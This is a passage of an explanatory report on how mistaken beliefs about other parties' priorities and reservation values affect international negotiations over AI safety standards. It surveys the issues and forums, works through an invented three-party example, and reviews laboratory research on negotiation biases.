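# Mistaken beliefs about other parties' preferences in negotiations over AI safety standards

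## What is negotiated in AI safety standards, and the terms needed to analyse it

Governments, AI companies and technical experts are negotiating common rules for the safety of advanced AI systems. Each party knows its own preferences but has to guess which issues the others care about most and how poor a deal they would accept before walking away. These guesses are often wrong. A delegation that misjudges its counterparts, meaning the other parties whose consent or cooperation it needs, can end up with a worse agreement than it could have had, or with none. Researchers have studied such mistakes for decades, mostly through bargaining theory and laboratory negotiations. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the preferences and can check each guess against them. Nobody can do that for talks between real governments about AI, so laboratory findings should be applied to those talks with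 caution.

### What the talks settle

An AI safety standard is a written set of requirements or procedures that developers, evaluators or governments follow to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It may be a voluntary technical document, part of a law, or a company's public promise. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) found no global consensus on the definition of "safety" or on the benchmarks, and noted that China defined risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments did. Negotiators make more progress on narrower matters. Negotiation researchers call each matter to be settled an issue, and four issues recur in the current talks.

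One subject of negotiation is testing before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a progression that begins with companies sharing the results of their own safety tests. Independent third parties, such as government AI safety institutes, then run tests too, for which they need access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Eventually, a regulator could hold back a model until its developer had run further tests or added safeguards. Some of this already happens. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the joint testing of Anthropic and OpenAI models by the British and American institutes. "Depth of testing" therefore covers several questions, including who tests, at what stage, with how much access, and what happens after a bad result.

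Countries answer those questions differently. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and pre-launch risks, but that current rules give outside evaluators no continuing place inside a lab while a model is in development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has proposed giving them one. The US government has so far asked for less. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing.

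Incident alerts are notices that one party sends to others when an AI system does something dangerous or someone uses one to do harm. Most of the bargaining is over which incidents require an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo said that Washington and Beijing would each first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or economies, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government could favour alerts in general and still object to a threshold that required it to report embarrassing failures.

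Parties also negotiate over the confidentiality of test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists three kinds of information that need protection: corporate intellectual property, state secrets, and the personal data of people who appear in AI datasets. Confidentiality can be partial. At a July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants suggested separating what companies should disclose to the public from what they should disclose only to institutions and evaluators. Confidentiality also affects testing, because deeper tests produce more information worth hiding. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), rival states would find it easier to cooperate on protocols, such as codified best practices, than on evaluations.

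The last issue is technical support for countries that have no frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the UN's AI talks, says this support could include access to AI applications, high-performance computing, and the skills to use it. The gap in computing power is wide. Tanner and colleagues report UN scientific panel figures showing that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

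### Where parties negotiate, and how each forum decides

The number of parties that must agree varies widely between forums, and so do the consequences of misjudging any one of them.

Bilateral talks between states depend on both governments agreeing rather than on a vote, so either can stop the process by declining. Each then publishes its own account. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two governments issued similar statements after the September 2026 summit, where they agreed to set up an incident channel, but used different names for the technology. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI". An outside expert quoted in the article pointed to a larger gap over whether the text defined an "incident" at all. Bilateral understandings can also cover subjects that other forums exclude. AsiaOne's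 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported one on military AI that November.

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote, as a platform for discussion that meets once a year for up to two days. Its remit excludes military AI. Every government has an equal seat but very little to block, because each session ends in a summary that the two co-chairs write themselves. Governments will have somewhat more to block at the second session, due in New York in May 2027, because its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. It will then again be difficult to satisfy all 193 states. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, calling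 agreement among them "almost impossible".

Technical standards bodies have the most elaborate rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes AI standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on SC 42's membership lists to score countries' capacity to set standards. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization agreement gives international standards a special status in trade, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* explains. The members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Companies have no vote and work through their national body or the experts it nominates. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards to support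 the EU's AI Act.

ISO and IEC work by consensus. The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define this as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any major group with a stake in the standard, together with a process that tries to take all views into account. Consensus need not imply unanimity, according to a note in the rules, although outsiders easily take the word to mean that everyone agrees. The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists, in consultation with the committee manager. When a delegation declares sustained opposition, the leadership first asks whether an important part of the interests concerned supports the objection. If not, the leadership records the objection and carries on. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed, and the rules state that sustained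 opposition is not a right of veto. The delegation can appeal.

Consensus in this sense governs the drafting. The ballots that follow are decided by counting votes, not by whether opposition is sustained. All national bodies vote on the draft over twelve weeks and, if it needs technical changes, usually vote again on a final text over six weeks. Each ballot passes if at least two-thirds of the votes of the P-members (the national bodies that participate actively in the committee) are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count. If forty P-members and nobody else cast votes that count, the standard passes with ten negative votes and fails with eleven. A single dissatisfied country therefore cannot block the text unless ten others also vote against it.

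In these ballots, a negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, and a national body may not make a positive vote conditional on changes. A delegation with a commercial or political objection therefore has good reason to phrase it as a technical one. Other parties learn from the comments what the delegation opposes, but little about how strongly it objects or what it would accept in exchange.

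Company commitments need the least agreement, since each company decides whether to sign. The main example is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen original signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company's central promise, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, is to publish the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. Because each company sets its own thresholds, the signatories did not have to agree on common ones.

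Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recounts that AI executives offered G7 leaders a common standards-setting framework in June 2026. In September, the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body that sets one standard for several rivals needs a decision rule, which the Seoul commitments did not need.

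### Preferences, and an invented example

Two facts about a party do most of the work in analysing any of these negotiations.

A party's reservation value is the value it would get without an agreement, and so the least it would accept from one. It depends on what the party can do alone. A government that can already test foreign models in its own institute loses less if talks fail than one that needs an agreement to learn what those models can do, so it can hold out for more.

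A party's priorities, as distinct from its positions, are how much each issue matters to it relative to the others. Two delegations may both oppose deep testing, one because its whole industry depends on quick releases and the other because it mildly dislikes paperwork, and only the second will give way for little in return. Direct evidence on priorities in AI governance is scarce, but the UN collected some before its first Dialogue. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that, among more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking is for governments as a bloc, so it does not show how much any one government would agree to on safety in return for computing power.

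Each party's reservation value and priorities are private information. The party knows them, but others know only what it chooses to reveal or what they can infer.

The following example illustrates the terms with three fictional parties, and its numbers do not estimate any real country's preferences. State A fears dangerous models from abroad and wants them tested thoroughly, with results it can see. State B has developers whose test results would reveal trade secrets. Coalition C consists of countries without frontier developers, which want help above all and worry a little that long testing would delay their access to new models. The three negotiate a level for each of the four issues, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most anyone proposes), and all three must agree.

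| Issue | State A | State B | Coalition C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing before release | high, 50 points | low, 20 points | low, 10 points |
| Confidentiality of test results | low, 20 points | high, 50 points | low, 20 points |
| Technical support | low, 10 points | low, 10 points | high, 50 points |
| Incident alerts | high, 20 points | high, 20 points | high, 20 points |
| Reservation value | 55 points | 62 points | 40 points |

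"High" and "low" show which direction a party prefers on an issue, and the points are what it receives if it gets its way completely. Otherwise, it receives those points multiplied by the setting if it prefers high, or by one minus the setting if it prefers low. Each party's points add up to 100, so it would score 100 under its ideal agreement.

An agreement might set testing at 0.8, confidentiality at 0.7, support at 0.6 and alerts at 1. State A then receives 40 points for testing (0.8 × 50), 6 for confidentiality (0.3 × 20), 4 for support (0.4 × 10) and 20 for alerts, for a total of 70. The same arithmetic gives State B 4 + 35 + 4 + 20 = 63 and Coalition C 2 + 6 + 30 + 20 = 58. Each party's score exceeds its reservation value, so the agreement lies in the bargaining zone, the set of agreements that every required party prefers to no agreement. State B's margin is only one point. If confidentiality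 were set at 0.6 instead, State B's score would fall to 58 and it would refuse, although State A and Coalition C would each gain two points.

Joint gain is the total value that an agreement creates for all parties combined, here 70 + 63 + 58 = 191 points. Adding the points assumes that a point is worth the same to every party. This assumption is harmless in an invented table, but it is a problem in real negotiations because there is no common unit for measuring a government's satisfaction.

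Parties usually raise joint gain by trading across issues, also called logrolling, in which each party gives way on an issue it cares less about in return for one it cares more about. Suppose a draft sets both testing and confidentiality at 0. If State B accepts full testing, it loses 20 points and State A gains 50. If State A accepts full confidentiality, it loses 20 points and State B gains 50. Both concessions together leave each state 30 points ahead. Coalition C loses 30 points, and would presumably want something on support before agreeing.

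The example is simplified. In real negotiations, issues interact (confidentiality matters more when tests go deeper), and a delegation represents ministries and companies that disagree with each other. The requirement that all three consent fits a treaty or a bilateral deal better than an ISO/IEC ballot.

### Wrong beliefs, uncertainty and conflict of interest

Suppose State B rejects a draft that State A thought generous. An outside observer sees only the rejection, which could have quite different causes.

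State A may have been confident in a false belief. For example, it may have thought B would settle for 50 points, when B's reservation value is 62. Or it may have thought B cared most about testing and made its concessions there, when B cares far more about confidentiality.

A may instead have been uncertain about what B needed. If A thought B was equally likely to need 50 points or 62, and offered a draft worth 55 to B, it knowingly took an even chance of refusal. That may have been the right choice, given what A stood to gain by conceding less. The refusal was bad luck, and A had no error to correct, though better information would have been valuable to it.

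Or the two may want opposite things. A prefers deep testing and B prefers shallow testing, and both can know this. A conflict of interest over one issue need not prevent a deal, because the parties can trade it against another. But the conflict can extend to the agreement as a whole. If A and B each had a reservation value of 90, there would be no bargaining zone, because no setting of the four issues gives them a combined score above 160. Complete knowledge of each other's preferences would help them discover this sooner but would not make a deal possible.

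Mistaken beliefs, uncertainty and conflicts of interest can be told apart by asking what would change if every party learned the others' true preferences. Mistaken beliefs would disappear and offers would change as a result, uncertainty would shrink, and conflicts of interest would remain. Only an experimenter can run this test. Negotiators' own explanations are weak evidence because they have reasons to overstate their reservation values and disguise their priorities.

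Recent exchanges over the pace of AI development show how hard it is to tell a mistaken belief from other reasons for refusing a proposal. When Reuters asked China's foreign ministry in September 2026 about American calls to slow frontier development, the spokesman objected to "threat narratives" and confrontation. Zhao, in his interview with The Indian Express, read this as a response to the framing, not a position on any particular mechanism. He also noted that Amodei's proposal for pacing came with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. A Chinese refusal to admit outside evaluators could therefore rest on a mistaken belief about what the Americans wanted, reasonable doubt about how they would use the access, or an accurate judgement that the whole package would weaken China's position. Zhao would not give percentages even for how much of the difference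 between the two countries came from their regulatory habits and how much from their positions in the race.

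## Mistaken beliefs about which issues matter most to others

In laboratory negotiations, most people begin by assuming that their counterpart ranks the issues as they do and wants the opposite on each. Researchers call this the fixed-pie belief, or the fixed-sum error, because someone who holds it sees the talks as dividing a pie of fixed size.

If State A in the invented example held this belief, it would guess that State B gives each issue the same number of points as State A does but wants the opposite outcome on every issue.

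| Issue | What State B wants | What State A would guess |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing before release | low, 20 points | low, 50 points |
| Confidentiality of test results | high, 50 points | high, 20 points |
| Technical support | low, 10 points | high, 10 points |
| Incident alerts | high, 20 points | low, 20 points |

A is wrong about how many points B assigns to testing and confidentiality, so it would choose its concessions poorly. If A lowered testing from 0.5 to 0, A would lose 25 points and B would gain 10. If A raised confidentiality from 0.5 to 1, A would lose 10 points and B would gain 25. But A would expect B to gain 25 points from the first concession and 10 from the second, matching A's own losses, so it would have no reason to prefer the second.

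A and B want the same outcome on support and alerts, but A believes their preferences are opposed. Failing to see that a counterpart wants the same outcome on an issue is called the incompatibility error. A might concede something on another issue to get B to agree to full alerts, which B would have accepted without the concession.

The fixed-pie belief is sometimes correct. As Pietroni, van Kleef and colleagues point out in *Emotions as strategic information* (2008), two parties negotiating over a single issue of equal value to both have opposed interests. The belief is wrong when the parties weigh several issues differently, or agree on one without knowing it. The experiments described below mostly use exercises of that kind.

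### How researchers measure the errors

The experimenter gives each negotiator a payoff table listing what that person will earn from each possible settlement of each issue. Neither side sees the other's table. The experimenter asks each negotiator to guess the figures in the other's table and compares the guesses with the actual figures.

*To Err is Human* (Drake, 1995), a dissertation on international negotiation, describes how a fixed-pie belief shows up in negotiators' guesses about their counterpart's payoffs. Negotiators who hold the belief guess that the counterpart can earn as much on each issue as they can, but with the payoffs in exactly the reverse order. For example, a car seller whose payoffs across the financing options rise from $0 to $4,000 would guess that the buyer's fall from $4,000 to $0 in the same steps. Negotiators who don't hold the belief guess payoffs that aren't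 an exact reversal of their own.

Experimenters detect the incompatibility error by including an issue on which both sides' payoff tables run in the same direction and looking for negotiators who think the other side's table runs the opposite way. A cruder test is whether the final agreement matches the shared preference. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson in which two of the eight issues were compatible, meaning that both sides preferred the same outcome, but 39% of pairs failed to settle on that outcome for at least one of the two. Agreements alone understate how common the error is, because negotiators who did reach the shared preference often thought they had beaten the other side on it.

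The fixed-pie belief can also be a matter of degree. Darling and Richardson, in *A Behavioral Simulation Model of Single and Iterative Negotiations*, wrote a formula for it, for a negotiation scored out of 100:

perceived payoff of the counterpart = w × (true payoff of the counterpart) + (1 − w) × (100 − own payoff)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the negotiator sees the counterpart's payoff accurately, and at 0, the negotiator assumes the counterpart gets whatever is left of the 100 points. Darling and Richardson built the formula for computer simulations and did not estimate w from real people, though they thought a value between the extremes was more realistic.

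### Thompson and Hastie's experiments

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, tracked these beliefs throughout a negotiation. According to Drake, 180 people played buyers and sellers of a car and negotiated its financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate, with five options for each. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side, while colour and tax were worth more to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions across issues. The participants estimated their counterpart's payoffs at the start, after five minutes and at the end.

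Most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own, though Drake writes that nearly all of them made this "fixed-pie" error. Many then learned during the conversation that both sides could gain, mostly in the first few minutes. Negotiators who judged the other party's interests accurately did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Yet a substantial number never noticed that they and the other party wanted the same thing on an issue, and settled for less than both could have had.

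*Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), a companion chapter by the same two researchers, reports that negotiators' beliefs five minutes into the talks predicted their results, but their beliefs beforehand did not. The researchers found this encouraging because it meant a novice who arrives with a false belief can still do well by discarding it quickly. The earlier beliefs may have failed to predict results partly because almost everyone arrived with the same error, leaving too little variation to distinguish good negotiators from bad ones.

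Early learning is correlated with higher earnings but may not cause them. For example, a negotiator with a talkative counterpart will probably both learn more and earn more. To test whether correcting a belief raises payoffs, an experimenter has to give the correct information to some negotiators and withhold it from others.

Thompson and Hastie treat the two errors as separate because they found that a negotiator who made one was not especially likely to make the other. This makes sense, because the fixed-pie error, as they measured it, is about how much an issue matters to the counterpart, while the incompatibility error is about which outcome the counterpart wants. A delegation that has corrected one error may therefore still make the other. State A, for example, could learn that B cares most about confidentiality and still assume that B opposes alerts.

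### What the errors cost in the example

Suppose all three parties in the example assume that every issue is contested and that the fair course is to meet halfway. They set all four issues at 0.5, and each receives 50 of its 100 points. Coalition C would accept, since it needs only 40, but State A needs 55 and State B needs 62, so both refuse.

Now suppose they discover that everyone wants full alerts. Raising that issue to 1 gives each party another 10 points. State A can then accept, but State B is still two points short.

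To satisfy B, they also have to trade across the other three issues. Raising testing from 0.5 to 1 gives A 25 points, while B loses 10 and C loses 5. Raising confidentiality gives B 25, while A and C lose 10 each. Raising support gives C 25, while A and B lose 5 each. Each party gains 25 points on the issue it cares about most and loses 15 in total on the other two, and all three accept.

| Draft | Each party's points | Joint gain | Who refuses |
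|---|---|---|---|
| All four issues at 0.5 | 50 | 150 | States A and B |
| Alerts at 1, the rest at 0.5 | 60 | 180 | State B |
| All four issues at 1 | 70 | 210 | Nobody |

Darling and Richardson's formula helps to explain why State A might never propose the third draft, which would give A 70 points. B would also receive 70, but if A's fixed-pie belief were complete, A would think B received only 30. A's estimate of B's points is 30 + 40w, where w runs from 0 (a complete fixed-pie belief) to 1 (an accurate picture of B). Even if A knew that B needed 62 points, it would expect B to accept only if w were at least 0.8. If w were 0.75, A would estimate 60 points and would not propose the draft.

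In the first draft, by contrast, A receives 50 points, so under the formula it credits B with 50 whatever the value of w, which happens to be correct. Meeting halfway looks the same to a delegation whether or not it understands its counterpart. When B then refuses, A knows only that B has turned down what appeared to be an even split.

The example's numbers are unusually symmetrical, and they don't show how often real parties miss such deals. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 laboratory experiments and found that agreements in which both sides overlooked a shared interest were pervasive.

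### Why people assume that others share their ranking

A simple explanation is that people use themselves as a guide. Psychologists have long known of a "false consensus" effect, in which people overestimate how much others share their views. Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, argue that this effect produces the fixed-pie belief. Someone who cares most about price infers that the other party does too, and so expects conflict over it. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, similarly says that negotiators fill gaps in complex and uncertain information from their own perspective.

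If the belief is a stopgap of this kind, modest evidence about the counterpart should shift it, and Pietroni and colleagues found that it did. In their first experiment, 98 students in Amsterdam each played the role of someone selling computers, who could earn up to 33 points on the type of hard disk and up to 17 on the monitor. Each student exchanged offers with a buyer that, unknown to them, was a computer program. After each offer, the buyer sent a message that sounded either angry or happy about each of the two issues. When the buyer seemed happy about the disk and angry about the monitor, students became less inclined to think that the buyer shared their priorities, and they bargained in a way better suited to trading one issue for the other. The reverse pattern strengthened the fixed-pie belief. A second experiment, which used photographs of faces instead of messages, produced the same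 results. Real negotiators can fake anger, however, so a counterpart could use it to hide its priorities.

Projection does not explain the incompatibility error and seems to predict the opposite. A negotiator who wants full alerts and assumes that others are similar should expect them to want full alerts too. Something must lead people to project an issue's importance onto a counterpart while reversing the preferred outcome. Being on opposite sides may be enough to do this. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), who write about disputes such as the one over affirmative action, describe a "false polarization" in which opposing camps overestimate how far apart they are. Partisans know that their own views are complicated and partly ambivalent, but do not assume the same of the other side. A negotiator who thinks this way would expect a counterpart to disagree on everything. This explanation would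 also fit Thompson and Hastie's finding that the two errors are unrelated, although none of these studies tested that connection directly.

Researchers also disagree about whether negotiators lack the necessary information or reason badly from the information they have, two possibilities that Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft (1995) set out in *"Fixed Pie" a la Mode*. The experiments in *They saw a negotiation* suggest that missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Neutral observers of a negotiation were more likely than the negotiators to detect the compatible interests, so the conversation must have contained some usable clues. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who had taken a side less accurate. Having a great deal at stake will therefore not necessarily make a delegation read its counterpart more carefully.

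### Mistaking a bargaining position for a character trait

Negotiators often attribute a counterpart's resistance to personality. *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* (Morris, Larrick and Su, 1999) reports a pilot experiment in which 120 MBA students negotiated the pay for a job, half as recruiters and half as recruits. Each recruit had a randomly assigned alternative offer, which was either good or poor and either certain or risky. The recruits' ratings of their own characters did not differ between these conditions.

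On a seven-point scale, the recruiters still rated recruits with good alternatives as more competitive than those with poor ones (5.30 against 4.40) and more stubborn (4.60 against 3.73). They rated recruits with risky alternatives as less sincere than those with certain ones (4.85 against 5.38). Only the difference in competitiveness was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the pilot is no more than suggestive. Morris and colleagues also describe an earlier bidding game in which players knew that their counterparts had to respect an externally imposed price limit, but still attributed the resulting hard bargaining to competitive intent.

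The recruiters misread the strength of an alternative, which is a matter of reservation values rather than priorities. The connection with priorities is plausibly indirect: a delegation that attributes a refusal to obstinacy has less reason to ask whether it made its concession on the wrong issue. In the example, after B turns down 50 points and then 60, A could conclude that B is impossible to deal with, when full confidentiality would have secured agreement. Morris and colleagues add that such judgements can confirm themselves, since a negotiator who expects little cooperation from someone may act in ways that discourage it.

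### Discounting an offer because a rival made it

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because it came from an opponent. Bazerman describes a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger in which people assessed an arms-reduction proposal. Interviewers told one group, correctly, that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it, and led another to believe that it came from President Reagan. Of those who thought it was Gorbachev's, 56% said it greatly favoured the Soviet Union, 28% said it favoured both sides equally and 16% said it favoured the United States. Of those who thought it was Reagan's, 27% said it favoured the Soviet Union and 45% said it favoured both sides equally.

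It is reasonable to discount another party's proposal to some extent, because drafters usually understand a proposal's consequences better than its readers do and are unlikely to write one against their own interests. But it is a mistake to conclude that a proposal that suits its drafter must harm the reader. Congressman Floyd Spence reasoned this way about SALT, the strategic arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. He said the Russians would not accept a treaty that was not in their best interest, and if it was in theirs, "it can't be in our best interest." His premise is sensible, but his conclusion follows only if one side can gain only at the other's expense.

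The same reasoning leads negotiators to undervalue concessions. Bazerman warns against assuming that anything the other side is willing to give up cannot be very important. It may well be unimportant to them and still matter to the side receiving it. Trades across issues depend on such concessions, so a delegation that distrusts them will distrust the ones most worth having. In the example, B knows exactly what full confidentiality is worth to it, but a real delegation reading a rival's draft clause would be less sure and could easily undervalue it. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, describe the resulting trap, in which a party that concedes nothing brings about an impasse and a party that does concede gets little credit for it.

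Thompson and Loewenstein's experiment shows that people can miss a good deal without misreading anyone's priorities. Twenty-one pairs of MBA students negotiated a wage for a union and a company, with costly strikes if they had not agreed after two days of offers. The wage was the only issue, so the students could not have misjudged which issues mattered most to the other side. They all read the same case description, and before bargaining each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The average was $10.61 on the union side and $10.46 on the management side, and strikes lasted longer in pairs whose judgements were more self-serving. Under the exercise's rules, the 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A strike of average length, 7.4 days, cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million.

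### Whether the errors survive the negotiation

Many negotiators in Thompson and Hastie's studies had found some joint gain by the end of the negotiation, but many had still missed a shared interest. In later role plays, experimenters asked negotiators to estimate what the counterpart had received from the final agreement, instead of asking them to complete a payoff table, a method the experimenters thought had serious problems for their purposes. Only a minority gave answers that fitted the fixed-pie belief. Most came closer to assuming that the counterpart had received the same as they had, even in exercises where the two sides' interests were opposed. In a follow-up, people tended to see negotiation as fundamentally a fixed-pie problem but to believe that their own agreement had treated both sides about equally.

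However, estimating a counterpart's total score is easier than knowing its priorities. Suppose the parties in the example agree to set all four issues at 1, and A correctly assumes that B scored 70, the same as A. A could still believe that testing was B's greatest concern and carry that belief into the next round of talks. The role plays therefore give some reason to doubt that the fixed-pie belief describes how people see a finished deal, but they don't show how well negotiators understand which issues mattered most to the other side.

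The same role plays also showed a generally low correlation between negotiators' accuracy about the counterpart's payoff and their own earnings, whereas Thompson and Hastie had found that accurate negotiators did better. The difference may be partly because understanding a counterpart helps to create joint gain but does not determine who receives it. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Thompson and Hastie linked accuracy to individual as well as joint profit. In talks on AI standards, the case for learning others' priorities is stronger when the aim is to make an acceptable agreement possible than when it is to gain an advantage for one delegation.

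Repeated negotiation does not necessarily correct the errors either. Thompson and DeHarpport (1994), in *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation*, had pairs complete four bargaining tasks. Judgements and agreements improved among participants who received a full account of their opponent's interests after each task, but not among those who learned only how well the opponent had done.

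### From student role plays to professional delegations

Diplomats and standards experts rarely get the full account that helped Thompson and DeHarpport's participants. They see the agreement and perhaps hear whether the other side was pleased with it, which is closer to the feedback from which people learned nothing. Long experience may therefore protect them less than expected. *Negotiating a deal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) quotes George Wu, co-author of a study of buyers and sellers, as saying that "even experienced negotiators are not immune", but he was talking about misjudging how far a counterpart will go, which is a different error.

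Delegations have an advantage over most laboratory negotiators because they work as teams. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that when at least one side was a team, the parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and found more trades and compatible interests than two individuals did. Private team meetings did not add to the advantage, and teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of non-friends. This suggests that a delegation drawn from several ministries and companies could understand its counterparts better than a close-knit one.

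Cultural differences might limit how far such results apply to international talks. Drake expected negotiators with a more collectivist outlook to make fewer fixed-pie errors than more individualist negotiators. She found that cultural orientation did affect errors, but no more strongly than other features of the situation, so knowing a delegation's country is a poor substitute for knowing its circumstances.

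Professional talks also have a past and a future, which most role plays leave out. *Opening the Negotiation System* (Hemsley, 2024) reports that scholars blame part of the divide between researchers and practitioners on the habit of studying negotiations as closed systems. A student gets a payoff table and meets a stranger, while a delegation may have dealt with the same people for years, studied their published positions and argued at home over its own priorities. The delegation might already know what students learn in the first five minutes, or it might hold a false belief about the other side that years of rivalry have reinforced. We can't tell from the student experiments which is more common. Professional talks also usually involve more than two parties, and the fixed-pie belief is harder to define with several counterparts.

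These results are hard to apply to real talks mainly because the experimenters mostly designed exercises in which profitable trades existed, so anyone who denied it was wrong. In real talks, a negotiator who doubts that such trades exist may be right. Two governments that each want above all to lead in AI have less to trade than a buyer and seller of a car, and their suspicion of each other's proposals may be partly accurate. In the written submissions to the UN, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which suggests that priorities in AI governance do differ at least between broad groups. Delegations to AI talks therefore have good reason to check whether their counterparts really share their ranking, but they cannot use laboratory figures such as Thompson's 39% to predict how often they will find that they were wrong.

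## Mistaken beliefs about the least that others would accept

A delegation that knows exactly which issues matter to its counterparts must still estimate each counterpart's reservation value, the least that counterpart would accept. Estimating too low has different consequences from estimating too high.

### Demanding too much and conceding too much

Suppose State A in the invented example understands everyone's priorities and proposes testing, support and alerts all at 1. Only the level of confidentiality, c, remains open. A then receives 90 − 20c points and State B receives 20 + 50c, so each point A gives up is worth 2.5 points to B. Coalition C needs only 40 points and receives at least 70 whatever c is. The outcome therefore depends on B, whose reservation value is 62.

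If A wants to give B just enough to accept, its offer depends on what it believes B needs.

| What A believes B needs | Confidentiality A offers | Result | A's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.6 | B refuses | 55 |
| 62 points (correct) | 0.84 | B accepts | 73.2 |
| 70 points | 1 | B accepts | 70 |
| 90 points | no offer | No talks | 55 |

When A underestimates B's reservation value, it asks for terms that B refuses and is left with the 55 points it gets without a deal. When A overestimates by 8 points, it concedes more than it had to but loses only 3.2 points. A large overestimate loses A as much as a refusal does. If A believed that B needed 90 points, it would see no point in opening talks, because no setting of the four issues gives B that many while leaving A and C with what they need. This failure is also the hardest to notice, because nobody has refused an offer.

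A needless concession matters less to the group than to the party that makes it. Joint gain is 208.4 points at confidentiality level 0.84 and 210 at level 1. A's mistake shifts points from A and C to B, but the parties still agree on the standard.

### Larrick and Wu's three studies

The best-known measurements of this kind of error come from three studies that Richard Larrick and George Wu published in 2007 as *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*. Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do, Study Finds* (2007) reports that each study had between 156 and 266 business students at the University of Chicago. Half bought parts for a motorcycle manufacturer, the other half sold them for a supplier, and they had 45 minutes to bargain over the price. In the first two studies, Larrick and Wu varied the width of the bargaining zone or the students' expectations about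 the other side's limit. In the third, they offered cash for accurate estimates of that limit.

Price was the only issue, so these students were right to think that one side's gain was the other's loss. But in all three studies they underestimated the size of the pie, which is the difference between the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay. Larrick and Wu call this the small-pie bias. As a result, the students also overestimated their own share. On average, they thought they had captured between 56% and 72% of the pie, when the true average was 50%.

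The true average has to be 50%, because the seller gets whatever part of the pie the buyer does not, so the students who claimed 70% could not all have been right, though any one of them might have been. A negotiator who took half of the pie and believed it was 72% must have thought the pie was about 69% of its real size. The cash did not remove the bias, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

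Program on Negotiation's *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?* retells Larrick and Wu's story of Jill, who would sell her car for as little as $2,300 and gets $2,450. Because of the fuss the buyer made, she thinks he would have paid at most $2,500. She therefore believes she captured $150 of the $200 available, or 75%. The buyer presumably has no idea that she would have gone $150 lower. Both can be satisfied with the deal, which may be good for a long relationship, but neither has any reason to examine how well they bargained. Larrick and Wu also speculate that negotiators overestimate how many of the mutually beneficial trades they have found, which would mean the problem affects priorities as well as prices. Their three studies did not test this.

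### Why bargaining corrects only one kind of wrong estimate

Larrick and Wu attribute the bias to what they call asymmetric disconfirmation, meaning that bargaining exposes some wrong estimates but not others. In another of their used-car examples, a buyer would pay up to $1,900 and the seller would accept as little as $1,500. Two buyers in this position might start with opposite errors, one estimating the seller's minimum too high and the other too low.

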